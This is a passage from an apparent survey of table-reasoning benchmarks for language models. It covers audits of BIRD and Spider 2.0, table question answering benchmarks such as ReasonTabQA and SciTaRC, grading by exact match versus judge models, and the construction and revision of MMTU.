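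Other errors would matter less to a score. For questions about patients' ages, BIRD's note defines age as the current year minus the year of birth, which is one year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come. Jin and Zhu reasonably count these items as wrong, but a model that follows the note will match the gold query and be marked correct. The 52.8% is therefore the share of questions that are faulty, not the share of answers that BIRD grades wrongly.

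The AI agent's count is probably too low. Researchers checked the items it flagged, although they read its arguments first and may have been too easily persuaded by some of them. The items it passed got a much thinner check. The agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors (86%), but when Zhu and colleagues later used it on 2,500 training questions that experts also corrected one by one, it caught only 24.5% of the errors. That rate can't apply to Mini-Dev, because the 228 confirmed errors would then imply more than 900 in a set of 498. The experts found 61.1% of the training questions faulty, and may have applied a stricter standard to them. The number of errors found in a benchmark evidently depends a good deal on what the reviewers consider an error.

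### A question about the French Grand Prix

Question 985 of BIRD's development set illustrates the work that goes into a single correction. The question is which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time in the third lap, and a note defines the slowest time as the maximum of the `time` column. The gold query joins lap times to races, keeps the third laps of races with that name, and ends with `ORDER BY time DESC LIMIT 1`.

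Jin and Zhu found three faults in it. The race takes place in many years, and it's unclear whether the question covers one of them or all of them. It's also unclear whether "who" calls for a name or a number. The gold query returns the driver's ID number, so a model that returns the name fails.

The sorting is also wrong, because the database stores lap times as text and compares them one character at a time. "11:00.365" and "1:45.300" both start with "1", so their order depends on the second characters, "1" and ":". Digits sort before the colon, so a lap of eleven minutes counts as smaller than one of under two minutes. In a descending sort, it ends up below every lap that took between one and ten minutes.

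To repair the item, the researchers rewrote the question so that it covers every year of the race and asks for the driver's ID. They also changed the query to convert each time into milliseconds before sorting: the minutes times 60,000 plus the seconds times 1,000, which makes 660,365 for the eleven-minute lap. (The table already has a column of milliseconds, so a model could have avoided the problem by sorting on that.)

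But the corrected query and the old one still gave the same result, because no driver in the data had taken long enough over a third lap to expose the mistake. The researchers therefore added an invented driver, number 1111, with a lap of 11:00.365. A query that sorts the times as text now misses the slowest driver and fails. Before that change, no model had lost a point for sorting the times incorrectly, though a model could have lost one because the question was unclear.

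### Sixteen agents on corrected questions

To find out how much such errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions at random and corrected 48 of them. They changed the query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the note in 17, often more than one of these. In six cases they also had to add data, as for the Grand Prix. They then ran both the original and the corrected versions of the sample through all 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard that they could get to work.

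Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. The relative changes ranged from a 7% loss to a 31% gain, and agents moved by up to nine places in the ranking. CHESS, which ran on GPT-4o, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first.

| Agent | Original questions: score (rank) | Everything corrected: score (rank) | Only gold queries corrected by hand: score (rank) |
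|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 71 (7) | 69 (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 69 (11) | 71 (7) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 68 (13) | 75 (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 81 (1) | 75 (3) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 81 (1) | 80 (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 75 (5) | 70 (10) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 (15) | 52 (16) | 58 (15) |

Much of CHESS's gain came from answers that were already correct. It went from wrong to right on 12 questions when the researchers corrected only the gold query, and in 11 of these, its original query already matched the new gold answer. In five of the 12, the annotator had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for SQL, lost points on two of the same questions because it had made the annotator's mistake.

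This suggests that some systems had learned the annotators' habits, and the whole group's scores fit that idea. Five of the 16 agents include a component fine-tuned for the task, in several cases on BIRD's training set. Their scores rose by 1.2 percentage points on average, while those of the other eleven, which use general models without fine-tuning, rose by 11.3. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of bad training data directly. With the same training method, a model's accuracy was 8.2 to 13.9 points higher when it was trained on their corrected questions instead of the originals.

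The corrections might also have favored some agents. The researchers revised each item until the o3-based reviewer agreed with it, and ten of the 16 agents ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which may interpret questions similarly. However, Alpha-SQL, which used a general Qwen model without fine-tuning, gained 13 points, so this can hardly be the main explanation.

Jin and Zhu compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represents the benchmark fairly well. The ranking on the original questions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected versions of the same questions.

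These numbers are uncertain because the samples are small. With 100 questions, a single score has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Ten of the 16 agents initially scored between 56% and 62%, so their original order was partly luck. With only 16 agents, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. The large gains are much less likely to be due to chance, because each agent was scored on the same questions both times.

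The new ranking also depends on what is corrected. When the researchers corrected only the gold queries, and not the unclear questions or wrong notes, GSR came third instead of thirteenth. The correlation between that ranking and the fully corrected one was 0.59. CHESS came first in both. The audit therefore shows that BIRD's old ranking was unreliable, but it doesn't establish a correct one, except perhaps for first place.

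The agents are also dated. Most ran on GPT-4o, and the rest on open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Zhu and colleagues later ran five agents on the corrected Mini-Dev set, three of them with GPT-5.2. OpenSearch-SQL, which had dropped to eleventh place in the audit, scored highest of the five at 88.2%, ahead of GenaSQL at 84.9%. When they corrected only the gold queries, the five agents scored between 2.8 and 4.8 points lower, so unclear questions and wrong notes still lower a newer system's score by roughly that much.

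### Corrections by the benchmark teams

Both teams revised their benchmarks before the audit came out in January 2026. BIRD (2025) published a new version of the development set on November 6, 2025, after five doctoral researchers, supported by engineers and master's students, had reviewed every item. In the release notes, the BIRD team credits Arcwise and other users for their suggestions, and argues that some ambiguity is inherent in language and a realistic part of the task. The 52.8% therefore applies to the first version of Mini-Dev, not to the questions that BIRD now offers. The revision also affects datasets that others built from BIRD. *BIRD Obfuscation*, for instance, removed 2,739 questions after comparing its set with BIRD's corrected development set and a filtered version of BIRD's training set.

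BIRD is still hard in its new version. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.97% on it and GPT-5 scored 63.30%. Both models scored within about 1.5 points of these results on the test set, which decides the official ranking. The test set is hidden, which protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing it.

XLANG Lab has revised Spider 2.0 at least twice. In July 2025 it reworded 71 of the 121 questions that have public gold queries. According to Jin and Zhu, this reduced the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six items. One reworded question asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but tells the model to divide deaths by collisions, which could give more than 100%. On October 29, 2025, the team updated the gold queries. Jin and Zhu used the August version, so their figure of 62.8% may no longer hold. In its note on the October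 update, XLANG Lab said it had repaired the scoring program and refreshed the leaderboard results, but not how many gold queries it had changed.

This affects how to interpret the 90% score at the top of the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard. In the August version, seven questions required an answer without quotation marks, but the model was not given this instruction. A system was unlikely to infer the requirement from the question, but its developers could learn it from the gold answers, which XLANG Lab made public in December 2024 so that people could test their own systems. The 90% score may mean that the October update removed most of the faults, that developers adapted their systems to the answers, or both. Only a new audit could show which explanation is right.

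Comparisons with the human score on BIRD also need care. Thinking Machines reports that a model fine-tuned on the corrected training data reached 92.97% on Mini-Dev with repaired gold queries, taking the most common result among 16 attempts. That is just above the human score of 92.96%, but the human score was measured years earlier against BIRD's original gold answers, so the two numbers come from different tests. Matching people on BIRD also evidently doesn't make a model as good as a company's data analyst. An earlier model by the same team scored 93.2% on the corrected set with 129 attempts per question, but 46.7% on the part of Spider 2.0 that uses SQLite, a small database program.

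Newer benchmarks try to avoid some of these problems. In BIRD-INTERACT, a model can ask a simulated user about unclear requests, so ambiguity is a deliberate part of the test. The benchmark's 600 tasks include follow-up requests, and some require the model to change the database as well as read it. BIRD-CRITIC has 600 tasks in four SQL dialects, based on problems users have had with their own queries. LiveSQLBench deals with contamination by adding new databases over time. Each release has a hidden test set that becomes public practice material at the next release, so outsiders can eventually check its answers.

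## Table question answering: from Wikipedia tables to industrial and scientific ones

Table question answering lets a model find the answer by any method, whereas text-to-SQL requires it to write a query. On WikiTableQuestions, a 2015 benchmark, the best models now answer about 90% of the questions correctly. On two 2026 benchmarks, the best scores are 68% for industrial tables and 77% for scientific tables, and only part of the difference from WikiTableQuestions is due to harder tables.

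### Reading the table or writing code

Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, illustrated the task with a few rows from a Wikipedia table on the Summer Olympics, shown here without the host countries:

| City | Year | Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1896 | 14 |
| Paris | 1900 | 24 |
| St. Louis | 1904 | 12 |
| Athens | 2004 | 201 |
| Beijing | 2008 | 204 |
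| London | 2012 | 204 |

The simplest questions are lookups, such as which city hosted the Games in 2008. Comparisons require checking a whole column. For example, 2008 and 2012 tie for the most participating nations, so a model asked when the most nations took part must name both years. Calculations can take several steps. To find how many more nations took part on average in the three later Games than in the three earlier ones, a model has to calculate both averages, 203 and 16.67, and subtract to get about 186.33.

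A model can read the table directly, copying the numbers it needs from the prompt and writing out the calculation in words. It can also write a program for a computer to run:

```
late = games[games["Year"] > 2000]["Nations"].mean()
early = games[games["Year"] < 2000]["Nations"].mean()
late - early
```

The program makes no copying or arithmetic mistakes, and it would be just as short for a table of 6,000 rows. But it fails if one cell contains "204 nations" instead of 204, a difference a reader would hardly notice.

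With either method, the model first has to understand the question. One of Pasupat and Liang's example questions is how many more "participants" there were in 1900 than in the first year. The gold answer is 10, so "participants" must mean nations, not athletes.

### Four older benchmarks

For WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang paid crowd workers to write trivia questions about Wikipedia tables with at least 8 rows and 5 columns. To get more than simple lookups, they gave the workers requirements, such as that a question involve calculation. Other workers answered the questions, and the researchers kept only the questions for which at least two workers gave the same answer. This left about 69% of the questions, or 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. The score is the share of questions for which a system returns the right value or list of values. Pasupat and Liang's system, which translated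 questions into a formal query language, scored 37.1%.

In *ReasonTabQA*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 91.25% for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the remaining errors are in the answer key. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) describes test questions on which two different systems gave the same answer, but it differed from the gold answer. When the researchers corrected the clear mistakes, all the models they tested scored higher. This method favors the two systems, though, because it can't find questions on which both match a wrong gold answer. Models have probably also seen many of the tables in training, which is one reason Qiu and colleagues left Wikipedia out of TQA-Bench.

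In TabFact (2019), a model has to decide whether a Wikipedia table supports or contradicts a statement. The answers are easy to grade, but a model that guesses will be right about half the time. FinQA (2021) uses companies' financial reports and mostly tests arithmetic, such as the percentage change in an item between two years. Its reference answers include the sequence of operations, so a grader can check the calculation as well as the result. Qiu and colleagues found that FinQA's tables average only 190 tokens, compared with 1,175 for WikiTableQuestions.

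*TableBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines fact checking and arithmetic with data analysis and chart drawing. Its 886 questions take about six reasoning steps on average, but the tables are again small, at about 17 rows by 7 columns. Wu and colleagues graded charts by running the model's code and checking the plotted values. They graded other answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the gold answer in the same order. This can give a wrong answer a high score. If the gold answer is "The total rose by 21", then "The total fell by 21" scores 0.8 out of 1 because four of its five words match. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring short answers in a fixed format. People scored 85.91 on the benchmark, well above GPT-4.

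### Industrial tables

ReasonTabQA has 5,523 questions on 1,932 tables (1,101 in Chinese and 831 in English). The tables come from statistical offices, city data portals and anonymized company reports, and cover 30 fields such as car manufacturing and supply chains. About a third have complex structures such as nested headers or irregular merged cells, and 28% of the material involves several tables or sheets. GPT-4o drafted the questions from examples written by experts. Two annotators then checked whether each question was clear and had a single answer that the table could provide.

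Pan and colleagues tested 29 models and also ran many of them on WikiTableQuestions. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | WikiTableQuestions | ReasonTabQA | Its simple tables | Its complex tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 91.25 | 67.58 | 70.15 | 62.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.91 | 66.20 | 68.36 | 61.36 |
| GPT-4o | 85.64 | 56.90 | 63.15 | 45.79 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 76.94 | 49.87 | 56.06 | 39.12 |

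Complex tables explain only part of the gap between the two benchmarks, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the complexity of industrial data. Such tables lower the scores, especially those of weaker models, but Gemini 3 Pro scores only 8 points lower on complex tables than on simple ones, and its score on the simple ones is already 21 points below its score on WikiTableQuestions. Difficult questions don't account for the rest either, since it answers only 74.64% of the easy ones correctly. Familiarity with Wikipedia may have raised its WikiTableQuestions score. Its score on the industrial benchmark may be too low, because Pan and colleagues required answers to match the gold answer strictly and because some gold answers may be wrong, as many were in BIRD.

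A training experiment also suggests that part of the difficulty is specific to the benchmark. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ReasonTabQA's training questions, rewarding code that ran, used the right tables and gave the right answer. Its score on the test questions rose by 12 points to 61.89%, above the 59.46% scored by GPT-5.2, which they list as a model without reasoning. The same training added only 5 to 6 points on WikiTableQuestions and three other benchmarks. The model evidently got better at working with tables in general, but about half of its gain on ReasonTabQA may have come from learning what that benchmark's questions and answers are like.

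### Scientific tables with written solutions

For *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 371 questions about tables from recent research papers, mainly on artificial intelligence. Two reviewers checked each question. Models received the tables in LaTeX, the markup language researchers use to write such papers. One table gives the accuracy of several AI models in eight languages under different test conditions. To answer the question about it, a model must identify which language is hardest for Qwen2-Audio and for which models a different language is hardest.

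Each question comes with a written plan for solving it. In this case, the plan has roughly these steps:

1. Select the rows for Qwen2-Audio.
2. For each language, average the accuracy figures in those rows.
3. Find the language with the lowest average, which is Korean.
4. Repeat the calculation for every other model, and keep the models whose hardest language is not Korean.
5. Return Korean and the two exceptions, GPT-4o-mini-Audio (Cantonese) and GPT-4o-mini (Russian).

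The average plan has about ten instructions, and the longest has 27. GPT-5 and Grok-4.1-fast tied for first at 76.8%, ahead of Grok-4 at 74.4%. These models are about a year old, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

Wang and colleagues classified 98 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 by the first mistake the model did not recover from. In 73% of cases, it had misunderstood the question or the terms in the table. Calculation errors accounted for 17%, using the wrong rows or cells for 7%, and losing intermediate results for 3%.

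Wang and colleagues gave four models the correct plan, which should improve scores substantially if misunderstanding is the main problem. The models' scores changed by +6.2, +4.3, +0.6 and −0.2 points, and none reached 50%. The researchers concluded that models have trouble carrying out long calculations even when they know what to do.

That seems right for these four models, but it may not apply to stronger ones. The best of the four scored 49.3% without a plan. The version of DeepSeek-V3.2 whose mistakes the researchers classified scored 73.6%, but they didn't give it the plans. Working from a plan may also lower scores. When the models wrote and followed their own plans, three of the four scored 5 to 10 points lower than with no plan.

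The most surprising result is that DeepSeek-V3.2, without its reasoning mode, scored 69.3% when it read the tables and 36.1% when it wrote Python. LaTeX tables are irregular, and small formatting differences that don't bother a reader can break a program. An agent that sees the error message and tries again would probably have a smaller drop in score.

TopBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, contains questions that call for a prediction. Models could run code repeatedly and look at the results. Of the eight models tested both with and without code on questions about a single case, four scored higher with it and four scored lower. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.55 to 0.60, while Qwen3-Instruct fell from 0.57 to 0.43 because it used the code to look up existing records. DeepSeek's models instead trained a statistical model in more than 60% of cases. Recognizing that a question calls for a prediction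 isn't always enough. On questions that compare similar cases, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 65% of the time, and 61% of the time when the prompt named the target column and the type of task.

### Misread cells behind correct answers

A model can misread a table and still give the right answer. In the Olympics table, it might copy 201 for London instead of 204. It would still be right to answer "yes" when asked whether more nations competed in London than in Paris, and a grader who sees only that answer would give it full marks. The same mistake would make the averages wrong.

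*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such mistakes data referencing errors and divides them into two types. An incorrect citation is a value, row or column in the reply that does not match the table. Omitted information is a part of the table that the model needed but left out, such as a row missing from a reply that should have listed them all.

To find these errors, they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 compare the models' written reasoning with the table, one segment at a time. They also showed it the gold answer, because without it the judge tended to believe what it read. A manual check found its verdicts correct in 92.67% of cases. These are some of the results on WikiTableQuestions, in percent:

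| Model | Correct final answers | Replies with a data referencing error | Share of those replies with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38 | 5.71 | 38.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14 | 14.04 | 46.89 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10 | 19.29 | 35.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.32 | 17.56 | 23.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.71 | 46.48 | 30.66 |

Based on these figures, about one in twelve of Qwen3-8B's correct answers came with a misreading of the table. The lowest error rates are uncertain because the judge was wrong in about 7% of cases.

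Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on table questions, is the clearest example of how a final-answer score can miss errors. The training raised the share of correct answers by 33 points, but the model's replies contained data referencing errors slightly more often. If its reasoning is longer, it may cite more values and so have more chances to get one wrong.

The type of question matters too. On FinQA, a third of Qwen3-8B's replies contained an error. On SciTab, where the task is to judge whether a scientific table supports a claim, 66% of the replies with errors still ended with the right verdict.

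Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or misquote anything reduced its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Results were better when a second model checked each segment of the reasoning and the first model rewrote any segment with an error. With Sonnet 3.7 as the checker, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose by 1.8 points, and a weaker model gained 12 points on TableBench. However, Sonnet had access to the gold answers, which are not available in ordinary use.

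Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small checker that works without them. It lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate to 10.1% and raised its accuracy by 1.1 points. For Distill-Qwen-7B, the error rate fell from 46.0% to 30.6%, and accuracy rose by 4.5 points. A second attempt often succeeds, which suggests that the models can read these cells and that many of the errors are slips.

All the models in the study are small or medium-sized. Stronger models probably misread tables less often, since the first mistake was using the wrong row or cell in only 7% of the DeepSeek-V3.2 failures that Wang and colleagues classified. But they looked only at wrong answers, so they would have missed any misreadings behind correct ones.

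### When two answers count as the same

Exact matching rejects many correct answers because they are worded or rounded differently, and it does so far more often for some models than for others. Wang and colleagues graded the same replies to their questions in two ways, by exact match and with Llama-3.3-70B as a judge of meaning:

| Model | Judge model (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 22.1 |
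| Grok-4.1-fast | 76.8 | 2.7 |
| Grok-4 | 74.4 | 34.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 31.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher than GPT-5 on exact match but 16 points lower when graded by the judge. The judge is much closer to human opinion. On a sample of 245 questions, it agreed with people on 97.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.5% of those from a small Llama model. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) reports 96% agreement between GPT-4o as a grader and a human grader on 100 answers.

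Metrics that measure the similarity of two texts are unreliable for grading answers. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) tested two of them on 175 answers written to be correct and 175 written to be wrong. SacreBLEU counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning. With both metrics, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. For a question about a town's population, where the gold answer was 1,375, a correct sentence got a BERTScore of 0.83 and a sentence that gave the population as 45,000 got 0.81. A judge model recognized 95.8% of the correct answers and 99.2% of the wrong ones.

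Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem but make the task easier. Wolff and Hulsebos gave a small Qwen model questions like those in TQA-Bench, but without the answer options. Its accuracy was 30 points lower on averages and 60 points lower on subtractions than in the multiple-choice version. They had also rewritten some questions, so removing the options may not explain the whole difference.

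Judge models have weaknesses too. For *ReCoQA* (2026), a real estate benchmark, researchers graded four models by exact match and with a judge model, and the two methods' scores were within 0.4 points of each other. The judge sometimes rejected a correct list because the items were in reverse order. It also accepted replies that listed the items when the question asked how many there were. The first mistake lowers a score and the second raises it, so the two methods can produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers. The researchers prefer exact match for their questions, which require precise answers.

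*TableVista* (2026) combines exact matching with a judge. The judge checks only answers that fail the exact match, so it can't reject a reply identical to the gold answer. The judge's instructions allow "713 thousand shares" for a gold answer of 713, but not 20 for 2 or 13.5 for 13.

Better grading doesn't help if the question asks for the wrong quantity. *T²-RAGBench* (2025), a benchmark on financial reports, uses existing questions, reworded so that each makes sense on its own. The paper examines 1,583 wrong answers and traces about 6% to faulty rewording. In nearly nine out of ten of these cases, the new question asked for a percentage instead of a value.

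### What a ready-made table leaves out

*Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* describes the usual setup as giving a model one question and one table. Professionals often spend most of their effort earlier, on finding the right data, combining several sources and correcting mistakes. Other tests cover some of this work. MMTU includes a task of finding a cell in a very large table, and some spreadsheet benchmarks include questions about whole workbooks.

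Ji and colleagues gave models the table so that they could study prediction separately from the search for data. But scores obtained this way overstate how well models would do the whole task, which includes finding the data. Qiu and colleagues found that models were up to 20% more accurate on single tables than on several linked ones.

Errors in the data can matter even more. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 154 problems whose tables had planted faults such as missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats. The models saw each problem with three versions of its table: the faulty one, the faulty one with every relevant error marked, and one that people had repaired. When the models could run code, they scored 39 to 59 points higher on the repaired tables than on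 the marked ones. Marking the errors made little difference to the scores.

The models also had trouble finding the errors on their own, and their success depended on the order of the rows. Reading the table directly, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant faulty rows in 43.9% of cases when those rows were near the top and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues then had models inspect several shuffled copies of a table and follow explicit instructions for handling errors, which raised the accuracy of five models by 4 to 19 points.

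How to handle an error in a table is often a matter of judgment. Suppose the number of nations is missing for the 1904 Olympics. Zhang and colleagues leave out a row if nobody can reliably recover the missing value, which makes the average for the three early Games 19. Wolff and Hulsebos counted missing values as zero in their tests, which would make the average 12.67. Leaving out the row is more sensible here, since some nations certainly took part, but a model that did so would be marked wrong under the second rule. An analyst would have to choose a rule before calculating anything, and when a benchmark uses a clean table, somebody has already made that choice.

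## MMTU: a benchmark of 25 table tasks drawn from two decades of research

MMTU is a benchmark of 25 table tasks. They include text-to-SQL and table question answering, along with work that may be needed before a table can be queried, such as matching two lists of customers, repairing mistyped values and turning a report into a relational table. Xing and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Michigan, first released MMTU in June 2025 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

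### How the researchers chose the tasks

Xing and colleagues looked for tasks in two decades of papers from database, programming-language and web conferences. They searched the titles by keyword, and also described what they wanted to AI research tools, which suggested more papers. They then read the candidates and kept the tasks that met three conditions:

1. Users face the task themselves, and it would normally take an expert to do it. This rule excluded problems internal to database software, such as predicting how many rows a query will return so that the software can choose a fast way to run it.
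2. The task has a single correct answer, which people have already labeled. This excluded summaries and the addition of useful new columns.
3. The tables are real. This excluded datasets with synthetic or deliberately altered tables.

The second rule is applied less strictly than it sounds. In the task of filling in a missing value, one model wrote "D. H. McFadden" where the gold answer had the full name, which is arguably only half wrong. For two other tasks, on finding a cell in a large table, Xing and colleagues made the questions themselves from a public collection of real tables instead of using labeled datasets.

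The selection also reflects who made it. Yeye He of Microsoft, who co-wrote the MMTU paper, had co-written the papers behind at least eight of the 25 tasks, including error detection, formula prediction and splitting a list into columns. These are established research problems, and researchers naturally use data they know well, but a different group searching the same conferences would probably have chosen a somewhat different 25.

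The tasks fall into ten categories. The examples here use the invented shop, and the counts are from the current version.

| Category | Tasks | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table matching | 3 | 5,797 | Decide whether "Ada Byron, Leeds" and "A. Byron, Leeds" are the same customer |
| Data cleaning | 3 | 4,819 | Find the mistyped name "Clleo" in the `customer` column |
| Column transformation | 3 | 4,202 | Predict the formula that belongs in the cell below the last total |
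| Table question answering | 2 | 2,709 | Say whether the table supports the statement "Ada placed the most orders" |
| Knowledge-base mapping | 3 | 2,646 | Link the cell "Leeds" to the entry for the city in a knowledge base |
| Text-to-SQL | 1 | 2,489 | Write the query that adds up Ada's spending |
| Table understanding | 2 | 1,999 | Return the value in row 30, column 12 |
| Column relationships | 3 | 1,850 | Notice that `total` is always `items` times `price` |
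| Table transformation | 3 | 1,001 | Write code that turns one given table into another |
| Table join | 2 | 624 | Find out that `customer` in one table corresponds to `name` in another |

### Fifty-two datasets in one format

Xing and colleagues rewrote every item from the 52 source datasets as an instruction, one or more tables, and a gold answer. About 71% of the questions involve a single table and 10% involve three or more.

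MMTU includes at most 1,000 questions from any one dataset, so that a few large datasets don't dominate. Tasks still differ greatly in size, because some draw on several datasets. Entity matching has 4,228 questions from seven datasets, while the task of writing code that turns one given table into another has 86. The overall score is the plain average of the 25 task scores, which can be confirmed by weighting each category score on the leaderboard by its number of tasks. A question in the code-writing task therefore counts about fifty times as much as one in entity matching.

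Finally, experts reviewed 20 questions from each task, 500 in all, checking whether the data was intact after conversion, the gold answer was right, the instruction asked for what the task required, and the scoring program worked. A sample of 20 is large enough to reveal a broken conversion, which would affect every item, but too small to find scattered mistakes reliably. If 10% of a task's gold answers were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 12% of the time, and finding one or two would give only a poor estimate of the real rate.

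Some of the printed statistics are also wrong. The MMTU paper lists 2,489 SQL questions and gives their share as 18.8%, but 2,489 out of 28,136 is 8.8%. It gives shares of 4.5% for Pandas questions and 11.9% for spreadsheet formula questions, but their counts (1,329 and 3,513) work out to 4.7% and 12.5%. The counts are almost certainly correct, because they add up to the stated 7,331 coding questions, or 26.1% of the benchmark, whereas the printed shares add up to 35.2%. These errors don't affect any model's score, but the printed share overstates the amount of SQL in MMTU by a factor of about two.

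### The revision of October 2025

The first version of MMTU had 30,647 questions. Xing and colleagues then used o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge whether each question was ambiguous and whether its gold answer was correct. They removed the questions it flagged, about 8% of the total, and released the remaining 28,136 as MMTU 1.0 in October 2025.

Scores from before and after the revision therefore belong to different tests. The MMTU leaderboard of June 2025 had o4-mini in first place with 63.9%, and the same model has 66.0% on the current one. These are the changes for some of the models with scores on both versions:

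| Model | First version (%) | MMTU 1.0 (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 3.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.9 | 66.0 | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 50.7 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8 | 45.4 | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large | 43.0 | 44.6 | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 26.8 | 3.5% |

The comparison omits DeepSeek-R1 because it is unclear which version of the model each score belongs to. It scored 59.6% in June. The project's pages now give 59.7% in one place, 57.9% in another, and 58.0% on the leaderboard, where it is listed as an updated release.

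Using one model to filter a benchmark could favor that model and others like it. When o4-mini rejects a gold answer, it would have answered differently itself. This removes faulty questions when o4-mini is right, but each wrong rejection removes a question that o4-mini would have failed and that models with similar training would probably have failed too.

The overall scores show no sign of this. The strongest models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, gained the most points, as one would expect from a neutral filter. Deleting questions that nobody can answer raises every score by the same proportion, so models with higher scores gain more points. In relative terms, the three OpenAI models gained slightly less than the models from Meta and Mistral.

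Scores on most tasks hardly changed between MMTU's first version and its current leaderboard. In data cleaning and table transformation, the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B all stayed within about half a point. More than half of the overall gain of o4-mini and GPT-4o came from just three tasks: text-to-SQL and the two on table question answering. Unless the scoring programs also changed, most of the faults that the filter found were evidently in the tasks that researchers had already tested the most.

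In text-to-SQL, all three models gained 10.1 points. For GPT-4o to rise from 47.7% to 57.8%, the filter must have removed at least roughly a sixth of the SQL questions, and more if GPT-4o had answered any of the removed questions correctly. In table question answering, o4-mini gained 10 points (from 78.5% to 88.7%), while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gained 6. The larger gain could mean that the filter favors o4-mini, or that o4-mini is better at these questions and so lost more points to wrong gold answers, in which case the new scores are fairer than the old ones. Finding out would require reading the rejected questions, which Xing and colleagues do not mention doing in their account of the filter.

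Some of the removals were surely mistakes. Jin and Zhu's agent for auditing SQL benchmarks ran on o3, a larger model than o4-mini, and could query the database, but it was still wrong about one in six of the questions it flagged. If o4-mini did no worse, it removed about 400 sound questions along with 2,100 bad ones. The faulty questions it missed are probably a bigger problem, since Jin and Zhu found errors in more than half of the BIRD questions they examined. BIRD is one of MMTU's five SQL sources, and MMTU 1.0 came out shortly before the BIRD team published its own corrections.

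### Scores in late 2025

GPT-5 leads with 69.6%, but it is effectively tied with o3 at 69.1%, since each score has a margin of error of about one point either way. The best chat model, GPT-5-Chat, scored 57.7%. The table's last column shows how far apart the nine best models are in each category, in percentage points. GPT-4o is not among the nine.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Chat | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Range among the nine best |
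|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table understanding | 92.9 | 59.1 | 53.8 | 47.0 | 39.4 |
| Table matching | 91.6 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 5.6 |
| Table question answering | 89.5 | 72.8 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 16.7 |
| Table join | 76.0 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 5.8 |
| Text-to-SQL | 71.1 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 3.6 |
| Column relationships | 64.8 | 45.2 | 58.1 | 31.7 | 23.5 |
| Table transformation | 63.1 | 44.5 | 38.3 | 34.1 | 24.8 |
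| Knowledge-base mapping | 61.2 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 14.2 |
| Column transformation | 52.1 | 41.6 | 45.1 | 36.9 | 10.5 |
| Data cleaning | 51.1 | 45.6 | 39.9 | 44.5 | 14.7 |
| **Overall** | **69.6** | **57.7** | **58.0** | **50.7** | **11.9** |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-Chat have almost the same overall score but are good at different things. DeepSeek-R1 scores 13 points higher on answering questions about a table and on finding relationships between columns. GPT-5-Chat scores 6 points higher on transforming tables and on cleaning data.

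The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from two Qwen models that can answer with or without intermediate steps. Using these steps raised Qwen3-32B's score from 37.9% to 50.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 35.3% to 47.7%. Qwen3-32B gained 25 points in table question answering but only 5 in data cleaning.

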